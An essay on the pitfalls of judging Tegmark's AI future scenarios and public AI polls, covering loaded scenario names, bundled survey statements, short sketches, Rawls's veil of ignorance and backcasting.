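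Striking out scenarios works badly for someone who is unsure. If she thought the AI had a 10% chance of being conscious, she could neither ignore that possibility nor treat it as certain. She would have to decide how much wealth could justify that risk of keeping a conscious prisoner, and she might first want researchers to learn more about machine consciousness.

Many people may have the same conflict without noticing it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports some public agreement that sentient AIs would deserve moral consideration, though less than humans. The large majorities in favour of human control and an off switch suggest that many of the same people want obedient AI. These two wishes are compatible as long as powerful AIs are not sentient.

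People also give answers that are hard to reconcile when they are asked each question separately. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a study of US opinion, 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% must have agreed with both. They might expect humanity to destroy itself using AI it controls, but some probably never compared their answers.

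### Names that take sides

A reader may reject "Enslaved God" or "1984" because of its name alone, and may judge any scenario with "utopia" in its name too favorably. In the exercise, 1984 became an option again as soon as the reader gave up on superintelligence, although she would probably never have chosen it by name.

Polls have similar problems. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 44% of respondents were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the "future development" of AI, while 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its "long-term impact" on society as a whole. The two questions may also have offered different answer options, so the wording might not explain the whole gap.

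*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises Blue Rose for emphasising that 69% think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, while playing down the even split on optimism. Choosing a headline figure is an editorial decision, as ITIF says, but so is treating the even split as the real public mood, since people were much gloomier about the long-term impact.

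Bundled statements are harder to interpret than loaded words. In *AI Principles*, 73% preferred a statement that opposed legal rights for AI, supported strong rights over personal data and condemned AI that tricks its users. The alternative favoured innovating first and regulating only after clear harm. This result doesn't show how many of the 73% care about legal rights for AI. Tegmark's scenarios are also bundles. His benevolent dictator scenario, for example, combines an end to poverty with a bracelet that can kill its wearer.

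Researchers could measure how a scenario's name affects people's answers by giving two random groups the same description under different names, such as "Enslaved God" and "Confined AI". To separate the properties bundled in each scenario, they could ask people to choose between pairs of futures, randomly varying who is in control, whether the AI is conscious and how people live, and then estimate how much each property matters. Tegmark's survey can't show this, because somebody who picks the benevolent dictator might like its comfort, its order or its variety of sectors.

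A reader working alone can cover the scenarios' names and compare only their properties. But a neutral name isn't always fairer. "Confined AI" sounds like a technical precaution, while "Enslaved God" at least reminds readers that the AI might be a victim. It may be best to read each scenario under two names, one from a supporter and one from an opponent.

### Details a short sketch leaves out

Conn summarizes each scenario in a sentence or two. She says that the benevolent dictator enforces strict rules, but not that it monitors everyone's body. She also doesn't say whether any of the AIs are conscious, so a reader who relied on her summaries could answer Tegmark's question about consciousness and still not know which scenarios the answer affected.

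Quick answers also tend to be shallow, and choosing a civilisation for the next 10,000 years surely deserves more time than it takes to read twelve sentences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examines what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when researchers asked them how an AI language model should behave. The typical participant spent 13 minutes on about 20 questions, and answers to this one averaged 40 words. The paper therefore treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than products of deep reflection.

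Longer descriptions can persuade readers without informing them. A novelist could make almost any of the twelve worlds attractive or horrible by choosing which inhabitants to follow. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes an experiment in which a brief conversation with a language model, prompted to argue that harming digital humans is as bad as harming ordinary ones, significantly increased people's moral concern. This could mean that people had never considered the matter and found the argument good, or that a fluent speaker can persuade them even without a good argument.

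Short sketches are a reasonable first step if readers then add facts and check whether their preference changes. Fathom's poll did this by adding costs, and support for international cooperation fell sharply while support for accountability barely moved. A preference that someone still holds after learning several unwelcome details is more trustworthy than an untested one. The details should come from both supporters and critics of the scenario, because otherwise the result will depend on which side wrote the test.

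### Whose life does the reader imagine?

Readers may judge a world by the life they expect to have in it. People who picture the enslaved god scenario, for example, probably don't imagine being the AI, or living under an owner who despises them. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 59% of financially comfortable people expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 40% of those who were struggling.

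The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. A reader can judge scenarios in the same way, but must still decide how to weigh good places against bad ones. Suppose that in the libertarian utopia 95% of people have a welfare of 10 and the other 5% have −50, while in the egalitarian utopia everyone has 6. Average welfare is 7 in the libertarian utopia and 6 in the egalitarian one. A reader who wanted the highest average would therefore choose the libertarian utopia, while one who gave priority to the worst-off, as Rawls did, would choose the egalitarian one.

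A reader using the veil also has to decide who counts as an inhabitant. If the reader had an equal chance of being any mind in the enslaved god scenario, with eight billion humans and one conscious AI, the chance of being the AI would be about one in eight billion. The AI's situation would then hardly affect the reader's judgment of the scenario, even though the AI did most of the world's thinking. If the AI ran as a trillion separate conscious copies, the reader would almost certainly be one of them. In the descendants scenario, a reader who counts only humans has no one to imagine being after the last human parents die.

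So the veil can't replace moral judgement, but it can help readers notice a careless one. They can imagine the same scenario as its ruler, an ordinary citizen, its most miserable inhabitant and its AI. A reader might find, for example, that they like the enslaved god scenario only when they imagine owning the AI.

### Refusing the way there

A person can like an end state but reject every known way of reaching it. Conn compares reversion to the life of the Amish, which many people might find appealing. Far fewer would accept the pandemic that precedes reversion in Tegmark's full version.

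The Collective Intelligence Project's results include a less extreme case. If AI automated many jobs, 57% of participants would want free public services for their community, and only 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The researchers suspect that people want the services but don't trust public institutions to provide them, since 56% distrusted their government to do what is right.

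Planners sometimes deal with this through backcasting, in which they start from a desired future and work backwards to the steps that could lead to it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants pictured the world they wanted to live in ten years later, then worked out what kinds of openness, governance and design could make it possible. They broadly agreed on a future of shared prosperity, with AI as a tool for achieving it. Such agreement is easier to reach at a workshop than in a world where some people would lose power or money along the way, so planners should also identify who could block each step.

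Backcasting is much harder over 10,000 years than over ten, and nobody can list every way of reaching a distant end state, so there is reason to judge the end state and the transition separately. If a reader likes the quiet rural life in the reversion scenario but rejects the pandemic that leads to it, her preference is still useful. She could look for a gentler way to get some of what she wants, such as a community that gives up modern technology by choice while the rest of the world keeps it.
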